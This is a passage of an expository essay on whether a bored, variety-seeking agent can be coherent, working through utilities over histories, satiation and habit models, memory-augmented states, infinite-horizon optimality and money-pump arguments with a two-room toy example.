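*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to that essay, opposes the idea with a toy model. An agent has sensors, a picture of the world and a set of possible actions. It estimates V(t), the number of future states it could still reach, and acts to make V large at some later time. After each action it feels a reward R(t), which is pleasant if V has risen and painful if V has fallen. When V stays level, the reward is zero, but adding a constant c to the reward would make the agent feel endless bliss if c is positive and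 endless suffering if c is negative. The author thinks that evolution gave humans a markedly negative c, which we feel as boredom.

A negative c can be useful. The author compares it to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours. The agent is trying to increase V, and R only guides it, so raising c would make the agent feel better about its situation without improving it. The author considers it wrong to eliminate boredom because doing so serves people's feelings rather than their well-being.

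The model shows how something other than a feeling could make standing still bad, but it is an imperfect account of variety because it counts the states an agent could reach, not those it visits. In the two rooms, the agent can always get to either room from the other, so V is the same whatever it does, and the model gives it no reason to leave A. The author anticipates the objection that people's dislike of boredom doesn't show that anyone ought to keep it, and replies that people should not tamper with boredom until they understand why they have it, and that contentment would end all further growth. The first reply is a reason for caution, but the second only works for someone who already values growth.

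A utility over histories can express a preference for variety more directly. Suppose a pill would stop the flows from falling, so that A gives 10 and B gives 6 in every period. The agent in the table would take it and stay in A for a total of 30, up from 26, so the pill is worth 4 to it. A second agent has the same flows but adds 8 to any history in which it visits both rooms. Without the pill, its best history is ABA, worth 26 + 8 = 34. With the pill, staying in A gives 30, while spending two periods in A and one in B still gives 34. The pill is therefore worth nothing to this agent, which would still visit B even if it never tired of A.

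### Histories that never end

With a fixed number of periods there are finitely many histories, so one is always best or tied for best. Unending histories raise two difficulties, and the first is that totals may be infinite. Without discounting, alternating between the rooms forever and repeating A, A, B forever both have infinite totals. Yet the alternating agent's running total is ahead from the second period on (16 against 15, then 26 against 21), and its lead grows without limit.

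The natural remedy is to compare running totals. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, the agent always finds the first policy's history so far at least as good as the second's. This ranks alternating above A, A, B but leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose someone pays the agent 1 to start its alternation in B instead of A. The plan that starts in A then leads by 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, so neither plan stays ahead.

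*An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017) gives conditions on preferences that justify two finer comparisons, average overtaking optimality and 0-discount optimality, for problems with finitely many states and actions. The first averages the lead over time, which here favours starting in A by 1. The second discounts both plans and lets the discount factor δ approach 1. The difference in value is 4/(1 + δ) − 1, which also approaches 1. By both methods, starting in A is therefore worth 2 before any payment, a difference too small to show up in the average utility per period.

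The second difficulty is that there may be no best plan, even when every total is finite. The procrastination paradox is the usual illustration. In the version in Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. On each day it loses nothing by waiting until the next, but if it always waits, it gets the worst outcome. This version does have best plans, however, since pressing on any particular day earns the full 10.

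*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which no policy is optimal. The agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Waiting until step 2 earns 0.5 and waiting until step 10 earns 0.9, so waiting one more step is always better. An agent that gets bored of a room would face the same problem if returning became more rewarding the longer the agent stayed away, and it could return only once.

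Both versions satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but a different kind of continuity fails, one that concerns histories instead of probabilities. A utility function is continuous in this sense if any two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Never pressing and pressing at step 1,000 produce the same history for the first 999 steps, yet the first is worth 0 and the second 0.999. The gap remains even if the agent presses later, so that the two histories agree for longer.

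Wyeth and Hutter show that continuity guarantees a best policy, provided that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. They adapt AIXI, an idealised learning agent that ordinarily maximises reward, to pursue any continuous utility function over histories. Without chance events, the argument starts with an infinite list of plans whose utilities approach the highest attainable level. Since there are only finitely many first actions, infinitely many plans on the list share one of them. Among those, infinitely many share a second action, and so on. The shared actions make up a limiting plan, and continuity ensures that its utility is the level the list was approaching. In the button example, the limiting plan is never to press. If never pressing were worth 1, the utility function would be continuous and never pressing would be optimal.

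The utilities in Wyeth and Hutter's example all lie between 0 and 1, so boundedness alone doesn't remove the paradox. Discounting removes it when the flows are bounded. If no flow is larger than m in size, everything from period n onwards contributes at most m·δⁿ/(1 − δ), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total is continuous. With δ = 0.9, the button is worth most at step 4, at about 0.547, compared with 0.540 at step 3 and 0.525 at step 5. If the prize doubled at every step, it would grow faster than discounting at this rate reduces it, and the paradox would return.

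The flows in the two rooms never exceed 10, so any discount factor below 1 gives the bored agent a best plan. With a factor of 0.9, the best plan is to alternate between the rooms, which yields a total of about 81, compared with 18 for staying in A. But discounting also makes the agent care less about later periods, which it may not want to do. Someone who thinks the last year of a life matters as much as the first has reason to compare running totals instead.

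Demski objects to requiring continuity of every agent. He shows that the requirement follows from a common assumption, that a program could compute an agent's utility from a full description of the world. Such a program can reach any required accuracy after reading a finite part of the description, so the rest can make little difference. It could never confirm that the agent will not press the button, because it would keep searching for a press. Demski still regards the preference as potentially legitimate. He proposes that agents assign expected values directly to events, without deriving them from a utility for each complete world. The agent then needs only a probability that it will eventually press, which it lowers each day it doesn't press. In the simple case, this leads it to press at once.

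A reviewer of the essay doubts that anyone needs utilities that no program can compute, and thinks it better to understand the computable case first. Demski concedes that his proposal doesn't rule out endless delay when waiting brings a real benefit. In that case, an agent could coherently keep believing that it will press the button one day, yet never press it.

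## The view that a small memory added to the state is enough

A utility for every history can express the two-room preference, but the agent needs far less information. To value the next period in A, it only has to know which room it is in and how long it has been there. Nothing earlier matters, because a room recovers fully once the agent leaves. Economists and control theorists use facts like this to keep utility as a sum of flows. Each flow depends on an augmented state, which is the ordinary state plus a record of whatever in the past still affects the future.

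For the two rooms, the record is the duration n. The augmented state is the pair (room, n), and the flows are

r(A, n) = 10·0.5ⁿ and r(B, n) = 6·0.5ⁿ.

From (A, n), the agent goes to (A, n + 1) if it stays in A and to (B, 0) if it moves to B. Each flow depends only on the current augmented state, so the reward is Markov again, and every history has the same total as before. For instance, ABA passes through (A, 0), (B, 0) and (A, 0), which gives 26.

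Adding the memory to the state removes the earlier obstacles. The agent that tires more slowly can now follow its preferred routine of A, A, B with this rule: stay in (A, 0), leave (A, 1), leave (B, 0). The first and second periods of a stay are different states, so the agent can choose differently in each. Koopmans's stationarity failed because an extra period in A reversed the agent's ranking of the two rooms. With augmented states, the comparisons before and after that period start from different states. After a period in A, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 6, and counting the period already spent in A adds 10 to both, which leaves their order unchanged.

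The record is also small. About a million histories are possible by the twentieth period, but they lead to only forty augmented states. The small size matters because if the record could be as long as the history, any preference over histories would become Markov, and the claim that some memory is enough would be trivial.

### A level of satiation in place of a count

Counting periods works when every period in a room is alike. Meals, however, come in different sizes, and a large lunch two days ago matters less than a small one an hour ago. Baucells and Sarin therefore use their satiation level, y, as the record. They first proposed this model in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007). Consuming an amount x at level y gives the flow

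v(y + x) − v(y),

and the level at the start of the next period is κ·(y + x), where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that the agent retains. (Baucells and Sarin write it γ.) The agent starts each period partway up the curve v and gets only the climb from y to y + x. If the curve flattens as it rises, the same amount gives a smaller climb to an agent that starts higher up.

Let v be the square root, x = 1 in every period, and κ = 0.5:

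| Period | Level at the start | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.41 |

The level stops rising at 1, because half of 1 + 1 is 1, so the flow never drops below 0.41. The total value of a stay therefore grows without limit, unlike with the boredom in the two rooms, where a stay of any length was worth less than 20. The flow almost halves after the first period and then hardly moves, so no single satiation factor λ describes it. The flow can't turn negative unless v eventually slopes downwards, as it would for the diner who would be sick after another mouthful.

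At its two extremes, the model turns into more familiar ones. If κ = 0, nothing carries over and the discounted sum returns, which *Satiation in Discounted Utility* treats as the case of long gaps between periods. If κ = 1 and there is no discounting, the flows cancel in pairs:

[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] = v(2) − v(0).

Only the total amount then matters, as in the textbook account of diminishing marginal utility. Baucells and Sarin want this result for very short periods, since two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart should be worth about the same as two eaten together. A model with fixed flows gives a utility of 2 for the slices eaten apart and 1.41 for the slices eaten together, however short the gap.

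A modeller can specify a satiation level but cannot observe it directly. *Everything in Moderation* (Baucells and Zhao, 2020) gives axioms that characterise the satiation model and a proof of concept for eliciting all of its parameters, including the starting level and the rate of decay, from consumption rates.

Gambles give a simpler illustration of why preferences can reveal the level. Suppose it is the agent's last period, v is the square root, and the agent can have one unit for certain or a gamble on four units or nothing. At level 0, one unit is worth 1 and four are worth 2, so the agent is indifferent when the chance of four units is 0.5. At level 0.5, they are worth 0.52 and 1.41, and the agent is indifferent at a chance of about 0.37. If an unsated agent would give the first answer now and the second one period after consuming a unit, it must retain half of its satiation. (This takes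 v as known. Eliciting v as well would need more questions.)

Baucells and Zhao also identify what they call a de-satiation motive, a reason to let the satiation level fall before consuming again. Agents with separable preferences lack this motive. In the numerical example, an agent with two units to spread over three periods gets a utility of 1.52 from consuming them in the first two periods and 1.62 from consuming them in the first and third.

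### Habits pull the other way

Past consumption can also make an agent want more of the same. To model this, Baucells and Sarin use a habit level r and make the flow v(x − r), so the agent enjoys only what exceeds the amount it is used to. After each period, r moves a fraction α of the way towards the amount just consumed. In their numerical examples, v equals the square root of a gain and −2.25 times the square root of a shortfall.

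If α = 0.5 and the agent starts with no habit, its first unit gives a utility of 1 and raises r to 0.5. In the second period, another unit gives 0.71 and going without gives −1.59, so the second unit is worth 2.30 to the agent, compared with 1 for the first. For the satiated agent in the table, the second unit was worth 0.52.

Both agents enjoy the second period less than the first, but the satiated agent has less reason to continue than before and the habituated agent has more. Someone who reports enjoying her job less each year may be tiring of it or may have come to depend on it. We can't tell which from her reports of enjoyment alone, but knowing how she feels away from the job would help.

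Baucells and Sarin combine satiation and habit by making the flow v(y + x − r) − v(y) and letting only consumption above the habit level add to satiation. They work out the best plan for an agent that chooses one of two goods in each of ten periods. Good A has twice the weight of good B, and only A is subject to satiation or habit. With habit alone, the agent chooses A in every period. With satiation alone, it alternates for eight periods and then chooses A for the last two. With both, it alternates for six periods and then chooses A for the last four. The published version of the model, *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, describes this as a trade-off between seeking variety and maintaining acquired habits.

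With three equally good options, the outcome depends on how fast habits form, which α sets. If α is 0.01 or less, the agent rotates through all three. At 0.05, it picks any two, alternates between them and never tries the third. At 0.1 or more, it picks one and stays with it, because starting a second habit would make the periods without the second good unpleasant. The combined model has to store two numbers per good instead of one.

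### Deriving the memory from the preference

The duration and the satiation level are both guesses by the modeller about which parts of the past matter. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, instead derives the memory from the agent's preferences. In his setting, the number of periods is finite, the physical state follows a Markov chain, and the agent chooses how much to consume in each period. A history records the states and consumption so far. A plan fixes consumption now and after every possible sequence of future states. The agent ranks pairs of a history and a plan, so it can compare the same plan after a good past and after a bad one.

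Haskell's axioms first require the ranking of these pairs to be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that small changes in the history or the plan do not abruptly change the ranking. Dynamic consistency requires that if the agent will prefer one continuation whatever state comes next, it prefers that continuation now. A terminal condition bases the ranking in the last period on a given utility for complete histories.

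The other two axioms concern present consumption. Under the first, consuming more today must be better if the utility of everything afterwards stays the same. This condition matters for habits, because extra consumption today can make the same meal less satisfying tomorrow. Under the second, given the agent's utility for each possible continuation, its ranking of risky continuations must not depend on how much it consumes today.

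With a further technical assumption, these axioms let the agent work out its utility one period at a time:

U(h, f) = W(h, c, M(h, U′)).

Here h is the history, f is the plan, c is the consumption the plan prescribes now, and U′ is the list of next period's utilities, one for each state that might come next. M turns that list into a single number, and W combines that number with c. In the ordinary discounted model, M takes the expected value, and W adds u(c) to δ times that expected value. M and W may still depend on the entire history.

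Haskell then merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and if both conditions still hold after the same step is added to each. The last requirement ensures that a merger never has to be undone.

One can do this by hand for the two rooms. The original agent has spent three periods in them and is about to choose its fourth. It judges each continuation by the flows still to come:

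| History so far | Next period in A | Next period in B |
|---|---|---|
| ABA or BBA | 5 | 6 |
| BAA | 2.5 | 6 |
| AAA | 1.25 | 6 |
| BAB or AAB | 10 | 3 |
| ABB | 10 | 1.5 |
| BBB | 10 | 0.75 |

ABA and BBA merge because both end after one period in A, every future is worth the same after either, and adding another A or B to both leaves them equivalent. AAA and BAA do not merge, because another period in A is worth 1.25 after AAA and 2.5 after BAA. The eight histories form six groups, each corresponding to one pair of room and duration, so the procedure identifies duration without it being specified in advance.

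Haskell proves that the merged histories carry enough information for the step-by-step calculation, and that no coarser memory does. Suppose another record also supports the calculation and gives the same utilities. If two histories leave the same record, every plan must have the same utility after both, and their records must still match after any common step. The two histories therefore meet the conditions for merging. This means the other record must distinguish all the histories that remain separate after merging, though it may distinguish more. In the rooms example, a record of only the last two rooms fails because it treats AAA and BAA alike. A full list of rooms works but separates ABA from BBA unnecessarily.

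The rooms illustrate the merging but fall outside Haskell's theorems, which deal with amounts of consumption, assume that more is better, and require a fixed last period. He leaves infinite horizons with limited memory as an extension. His method also relies on comparing the same future after different pasts. An agent never faces that choice, so an observer could not establish every merger from behaviour alone.

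The memory may also contain beliefs, since an agent might leave A because it has learned something about the room rather than because it is tired of being there. Haskell gives further conditions under which the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. Without those conditions, the two can remain mixed, as in his example where a single number for anxiety both raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster and lowers its present utility. It may be impossible to tell from the agent's behaviour which effect is causing it.

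### How large the memory must be

Suppose the flow in A falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and then stays at 2.5, and B also stops getting worse in its third period. The agent then has to distinguish only durations of 0, 1, and 2 or more for each state, so six augmented states are enough however long it lives. Four are enough if the reward depends on the move into the next period, because the next period in A gives 2.5 whether the agent has spent two periods there or twenty.

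If the decline never stops, every duration leads to a different next flow, so no finite set of augmented states is exactly right for an unlimited horizon. The record is still one whole number, though, and in practice the agent can cap it. If the agent treats every period after the tenth of a stay as worth nothing, it needs only eleven durations per room and undervalues an endless stay in A by about 0.02 out of 20.

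A satiation level is harder to assess, because a single number can record a whole history. In the example with κ = 0.5, if each visit to A counts as one unit, the level for A is 0.625 after ABA and 0.5 after BBA. In binary these are 0.101 and 0.100, where the digits after the point show the visits to A as 1s, with the most recent first. Any two different histories of the same length give different levels, and so different flows from the next visit. Haskell's procedure would therefore merge none of them.

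The level is still a compact memory because old visits hardly affect it. If two histories agree on the last ten periods, their levels differ by less than 0.001 and their next flows by at most about 0.03. An agent that can tolerate small errors may therefore forget the distant past. Haskell's minimality result concerns exact equality, so it doesn't measure how much memory an agent saves by tolerating such errors.

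Agents with other preferences need to remember other things. The agent that added 8 to any history in which it visited both rooms needs to remember the duration and whether it has visited both. The agent whose utility was the square of its total needs to remember its running total as well. When that total is 0, the agent prefers an even chance of a further 5 or 16 to a certain 11, because the expected utilities are 140.5 and 121. When the total is 100, it prefers the certain 11, which gives 12,321 against 12,240.5 for the gamble. Haskell points out that work on risk-sensitive control already adds the reward accumulated so far to the state.

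A small memory can't capture every preference. Suppose an agent is in one of two states each period and cares only about whether its second ten periods mirror its first ten. After ten periods, each of its 1,024 possible histories calls for a different continuation, so the memory must distinguish all of them. Such an agent may still meet every von Neumann–Morgenstern condition. A small memory is enough for boredom because boredom depends on a few features of the past, but coherence doesn't guarantee that every preference does.

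### Remembering shares instead of durations

In *History-dependent Preferences*, Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026) use a different record, the share of past periods in which the agent chose each option. Their agent compares choosing an option after one history with choosing the same or another option after a second history. They study how attractive the next choice is, not plans for the future.

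Under two axioms, the past matters only through the share of periods spent on each option. Neither repeating the whole history nor reordering it may change how attractive an option is. If two histories contain the options in the same proportions, repeating each until they are equally long makes them reorderings of each other, so any option must be equally attractive after both. A third axiom makes the value of an option A independent of which other options filled the remaining periods, so only A's own share matters.

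These axioms allow the value of an option to rise with its share as well as fall. It can also do first one and then the other, as with a song that grows on a listener before it becomes tiresome. For boredom, Dolgopolov and colleagues add a taste for variety, by which choosing an option never makes it more attractive next time. Their consistency axiom compares A after one history with B after another of equal length. If A is at least as attractive, it must remain so when the first history gains a period of A and the second a period of B, and the converse must hold too. With continuity and two conditions that exclude degenerate cases, they obtain

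value of A = (1 − share of A)·u(A),

where u(A) is A's intrinsic utility. The formula comes from an earlier paper, *A Taste for Variety*, which applied it to agents that plan ahead.

The formula satisfies the consistency axiom. If A fills m of ℓ past periods, its value is u(A)·(ℓ − m)/ℓ. After one more visit to A, it is u(A)·(ℓ − m)/(ℓ + 1). The visit multiplies the value by ℓ/(ℓ + 1), which depends only on the length of the history. A visit to B therefore shrinks B's value in the same proportion as a visit to A shrinks A's, and their order stays the same.

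For the two rooms, let u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 6. After one period in A, the share of A is 1, so another period there is worth nothing. The same is true after a hundred periods in A, so the formula poorly describes an agent whose interest fades gradually over a stay.

The length of the stay does matter once the agent leaves. After one period in A and one in B, A is worth 5 again. After a hundred periods in A and one in B, A is worth only about 0.1, and the agent would have to stay away for a hundred periods to bring it back to 5. The formula weights old and recent choices equally, so each new choice matters less as the history grows.

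The original two-room agent violates the first two axioms. A is worth 5 after one period in A but 2.5 after two, so repeating the history changes A's value. A is worth 10 after AB but 5 after BA, so changing the order also changes its value.

Dolgopolov and colleagues also consider a weaker form of the axiom on repetition, under which repeating the history can make an option less attractive but never more. This form allows the fall from 5 to 2.5. It also allows an agent for which each past visit to A halves the value of the next one, no matter when the visit took place. This agent satisfies the axiom on order as well, but its boredom never wears off.

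However, the corollary in which they use the weaker axiom also assumes what they call alternative-concavity. If A is at least as attractive after each of two histories as after a third, it must also be at least as attractive after the first two joined together as after the third. If all three are the same history h, A must be at least as attractive after h repeated twice as after h once, and the same holds for further repetitions. The weaker axiom says that repetition can't make A more attractive, so under both assumptions repetition leaves A equally attractive, and the original axiom holds again. Keeping the fall from 5 to 2.5 therefore requires giving up alternative-concavity.

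They also show that an agent with these preferences cannot have a limited memory. Suppose that only the last K choices matter. Take a history that contains both A and B, and repeat it K times. It can then be rearranged so that the last K choices are all A, or so that they are all B. By the axioms on repetition and order, neither repeating nor rearranging a history changes the value of any option, so a past full of A and a past full of B must count the same. The history then has no effect at all. A tired agent whose decline stops after three periods does have a limited memory, but the result does not apply to it because the order of its past matters.

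### How a room recovers

With the pair (room, duration) as the state, satiation disappears completely after every move, because each move sets the duration to zero. After a hundred periods in A, when another period there is worth almost nothing, the agent can spend one period in the corridor and return to A, which is then worth 10 again. People don't always recover this quickly. Someone who is tired of a job after ten years is still tired of it after a day off.

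A full reset therefore favours exits of a single period, since a longer absence gains nothing more in recovery. To see how much depends on this, suppose that B always gives 6 and never becomes tiresome. A starts at 10, and each visit halves what the next one would give. Under gradual recovery, each period away closes half of the remaining gap to 10. The agent repeatedly spends one period in A and then some number of periods in B:

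| Periods in B between visits | Average flow with a full reset | Average flow with gradual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 7.33 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.83 |

With a full reset, the agent should return to A after one period away. With gradual recovery, it should wait two periods, because a visit to A then gives about 8.6 instead of 6.7. Staying in A for a second period is not worthwhile in either case, since that period gives at most 5.

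In Baucells and Sarin's model, satiation also fades gradually. In the example with κ = 0.5, an agent that has consumed one unit per period for a long time gets a utility of 0.41 from the next unit. After one period without consumption it would get 0.52, and after two, 0.62. κ governs both how strongly satiation builds up and how slowly it fades. Baucells and Sarin acknowledge that the two rates could differ, with satiation rising faster during consumption than it falls afterwards. The model would then need another parameter but no additional memory.

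Recovery can also give an agent a reason to leave a room while that room is still the better one. In one of Baucells and Sarin's ten-period examples, which includes a slight habit effect, A gives 0.67 in the first period. In the second, A would give 0.42 and B 0.29. Under the best plan, the agent still chooses B, because A then gives 0.54 in the third period instead of 0.39. An agent that always takes the larger immediate flow chooses A ten times and ends up with 3.91, compared with 4.16 under the best plan and 4.12 from alternating between the two rooms.

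Gradual recovery needs a larger record than a full reset, because the agent must track the rooms it has left as well as the one it is in. An agent with ten rooms needs a satiation level for each of them, whereas with a full reset it needs only its present room and how long it has been there.

With a full reset, the model's results also depend heavily on how the modeller divides states. If the modeller splits A into two states, the half by the window and the half by the door, the agent can escape boredom by crossing the room every period. Gradual recovery reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because each half still recovers a little while the agent is in the other. The modeller can fix this by attaching the satiation level to whatever the agent tires of, which might be the whole room or something that several rooms share. For example, a heavy lunch makes a rich dinner less appealing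 even if the two meals have no dish in common.

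## The view that coherence over histories forbids too little

The last two answers make a bored agent coherent by including its past in what it values, either as a whole history or as a short record, such as how long it has been in its current state. But if any fact about the past can be included, it is hard to see what behavior would count as incoherent.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that turns any behaviour into the pursuit of utility. It starts from the agent's policy, which fixes an action a after every possible history h, and defines

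U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent adds these numbers up over time. Its own policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that leads it to act differently earns less.

For example, an agent might choose its rooms by the digits of π, going to A when the next digit is odd and to B when it is even. U gives it 1 for each period it spends in the room the digits pick, however tired it is of that room. The first four digits are 3, 1, 4 and 1, so going to A, A, B and A earns 4, while staying in A throughout earns 3. In a simpler version from AI Impacts, the utility function could give 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other.

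Shah argues against the idea that a very capable AI must pursue dangerous goals because it would have no inconsistencies for people to exploit. He also considers whether the construction leaves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with no content. He points out that most of their conditions are about lotteries. When outcomes are certain, the conditions require only a consistent ranking, and an observer who sees one history can always rank it first.

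Coherence over histories does forbid some preferences once gambles are included. The original two-room agent preferred BAB for certain to an even chance of AAA or ABA. If it reversed that preference when a coin flip might replace either option with BBB, it would violate independence, even with whole histories as outcomes. But the same method could remove this violation. If the history includes the coin flip, BAB after a flip is a different outcome from BAB without one, and the two choices no longer conflict.

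### What happens to money pumps

The usual evidence that incoherence is a fault comes from money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a new colleague: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The colleague prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays much more. She also prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, because each step up in prestige costs her only a little salary. She pays the dean $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges she has her first contract back and $60 less. A diachronic Dutch book does the same with bets made at different times. The agent finds each bet acceptable when it is offered, but together they guarantee a loss.

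The blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, asks what has gone wrong in such a cycle. If the professor cares only about her contract, nothing has gone wrong, because she is back where she began. If she also cares about money, then her situation includes her money, and she has ended up somewhere worse. But she could have foreseen that, and someone who plans ahead would not complete the cycle. On this view, the pump works only on a person who treats each offer as the last, and such a person would do badly even without cycles. For example, she would never take a worse job for a year, even if it were the only way to get her favourite one.

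When whole histories are the outcomes, the money pump no longer shows that any agent is incoherent. The professor's history contains three exchanges and $60 in payments, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions allow her to prefer that history to every other. They also allow a gambler to prefer the history in which he makes all the losing bets.

In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist argues against taking histories as the outcomes, partly because coherence would then forbid too little. Preferences that looked completely different at every moment would pass as rational. It would also be strange that many people take money pumps and diachronic Dutch books seriously if decision theory had never been about successive choices. And outside thought experiments, nobody chooses between two complete futures or has ready preferences about them. People would have to work those preferences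 out from how they feel about the events in each future.

That last complaint is fair as a description of people, but it doesn't count against the two-room agent, whose ranking of histories does come from single-period flows. The complaint that too much passes as rational is more serious.

### A fee for every move

Suppose a doorkeeper charges the two-room agent a fee worth 1 unit of utility for each move. Over four periods, three of its options are now:

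| Rooms visited | Sum of flows | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 18.75 | 0 | 18.75 |
| A, B, A, A | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| A, B, A, B | 32 | 3 | 29 |

No history is worth more than 29, so the agent can still do no better than alternate.

The agent's preferences again look cyclic to an observer who records only the rooms, but this time the agent is 2 poorer when it returns to A in the third period, and it is about to pay again. But Gustafsson defines preferring B to A as finding B at least as good as A but not A at least as good as B. By that definition nobody, rational or not, can prefer each room to the other at once, so the observer's description must be wrong.

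By the agent's own ranking, it has gained 10.25 by paying 3. Gustafsson counts an agent as exploited if it knowingly ends up with an outcome it could have had by refusing every offer, but made worse in one respect, such as having less money. The doorkeeper has exploited the agent by the third period if an outcome is just the room the agent is in and the money it has left. But he hasn't if an outcome is a history, because refusing every offer would have meant staying in A throughout, which is a different history from the agent's.

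If the fee rises above 1, the agent moves twice instead of three times, and its total is 31 minus two fees. This total falls to 18.75 when the fee reaches 6.125, and at any higher fee the agent stays in A. The doorkeeper can therefore collect at most 12.25, and he can never leave the agent with less than the 18.75 it would have had without him. A real money pump has no such lower limit. Gustafsson describes one in which an agent whose cyclic preferences wouldn't change if a penny were added to every outcome pays over $1,000,000 for what it could have kept for free.

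Paying to get back to where one started is also ordinary. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped its customer, who isn't worried. Someone who buys a return ticket ends up at home with less money, but she has had the trip.

But this defence is a little too easy, because the professor could also use it by claiming to value a history with three exchanges in it. The agent that follows the digits of π could likewise claim to value its own history, however much the doorkeeper charged it. To count the bored agent as coherent and the professor as incoherent, we need a relevant difference between them.

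### Cycles that remain irrational

One of nostalgebraist's commenters, fbacus, thinks that money pumps can still have a point if outcomes are histories. His example is someone who likes a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. She keeps paying to return to the same shirts, but she gets what she wants each time.

Now suppose she holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She swaps the red ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to get the red one back. She will still wear red on Monday, but she has lost a dollar. All three preferences are about the same day, so a change of day can't explain them.

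The argument depends on her caring only about which shirt she wears when and how much money she has. If she also enjoyed trading tickets, she might think the dollar well spent. But fbacus thinks it safe to assume that people's preferences are coarse enough that the trades themselves don't matter. He has a similar answer to the objection that nobody has preferences about complete histories. People are indifferent to most details, so a theory can group histories together, such as all those in which she wears red next Monday and has $1,000.

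As nostalgebraist's argument suggests, this version of the pump fails if she knows all three offers in advance. She can then see that taking a green ticket will lead to her paying for a red one. She prefers yellow to that, so she accepts the first swap, refuses the second and loses nothing.

But Gustafsson has a pump that works on people with foresight, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Applied to the shirts, it goes like this. She starts with the red ticket, and a trader lays out three offers in advance:

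1. She can pay $1, keep the red ticket and end the trading.
2. If she refuses, she can swap red for green, which also ends the trading.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap red for yellow.

At the third offer she would take yellow, since she prefers it to red. The second offer is therefore a choice between green and yellow, and she would take green. The first offer is then a choice between red with a dollar less and green. As long as she prefers red to green by more than a dollar, she pays. She could have refused all three offers and kept the ticket and the dollar, but she paid because she planned ahead. So planning does not protect every agent with cyclic preferences, though nostalgebraist suggests it would.

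The same test applies to the two rooms if someone sells tickets for whole histories before the first period. The bored agent would pay up to 4.5 to exchange AAA for BAB, and then up to 4 to exchange BAB for ABA. It would pay nothing to exchange ABA for AAA, because that would take it from 26 to 17.5. A different agent might prefer ABA to BAB, BAB to AAA, and AAA to ABA, and the trader could pump that agent just as he pumped the shirt owner. So coherence over histories does forbid cycles among histories, though such a cycle may never show up in how an agent moves between the rooms. The trading has to happen in advance, because nobody can sell a history that begins in B to an agent that has already spent a period in A. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument depends on such trades being possible.

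### What an agent may remember

The Upfront Money Pump works backwards from the last offer. This depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The series of choices can be drawn as a tree, with a branch for each option. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree can depend only on the parts that the agent can still reach from there.

A common objection is that this assumes an agent without memory. A shirt owner with a memory could look over the tree at the start, resolve to refuse all three offers, and stick to it. She would keep her ticket and her dollar without giving up her cyclic preferences. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

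Gustafsson asks how she manages to stick to her plan. At the third offer she prefers yellow to red, so she may be acting against her own preference, which he considers irrational. Or perhaps making the plan changed her preference. Then she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument recommends. Or the plan may have made her unable to accept the offer, but then she was able to bind herself at the start, an option the original problem didn't contain. Finally, she may care about keeping to her plan, so that she is choosing between red as planned and yellow in breach of the plan. Gustafsson replies that having once decided something is no reason to do it after the grounds for the decision have gone. He also thinks that wanting not to be a money pump gives her no reason to stick to the plan, because by the time that wish could affect her choice, the chance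 to keep everything for free is a sunk cost.

Whether or not this reply succeeds, the objection doesn't affect the bored agent, because separability doesn't require it to forget anything that matters to it. Suppose two agents have each just spent one period in A and are equally tired of it. One could have gone to B but chose A, while the other found the door to B locked. The door is now open. Separability requires that the same choices be rational for both, and for the bored agent they are, since its next flow depends on where it has been, not on where it could have gone. The woman who wants a life with several jobs also satisfies separability, because the jobs she has held are part of every life she can still lead and so part of the outcomes still open to her.

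An agent may take into account the path it took, as long as that path makes a difference to the outcomes it can still reach, but it is supposed to ignore the paths it did not take. This line is hard to draw. In a well-known example, which Gustafsson takes from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has a treat that she can give to either Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Machina concluded that it can be rational to consider the part of the decision tree that is no longer reachable. Gustafsson answers that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, so the mother needs to consider only the outcomes she can still reach.

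That seems right, but it was fair because Benjamin had an equal chance, and this is a fact about a branch not taken. So an outcome can include such facts if they bear on something worth caring about. Separability alone doesn't exclude "red when I could have kept my dollar"; excluding it requires a further rule about what an outcome may include.

### Value only at the end

John Wentworth has a different way to restore content, which is to limit utility to how things stand at the end. His *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concerns a Markov decision problem without chance events. The agent receives no reward along the way, and only the final state has value. The best value it can reach from a state s at time t is then

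V_t(s) = the largest V_{t+1}(s′) among the states s′ it can reach in one step from s.

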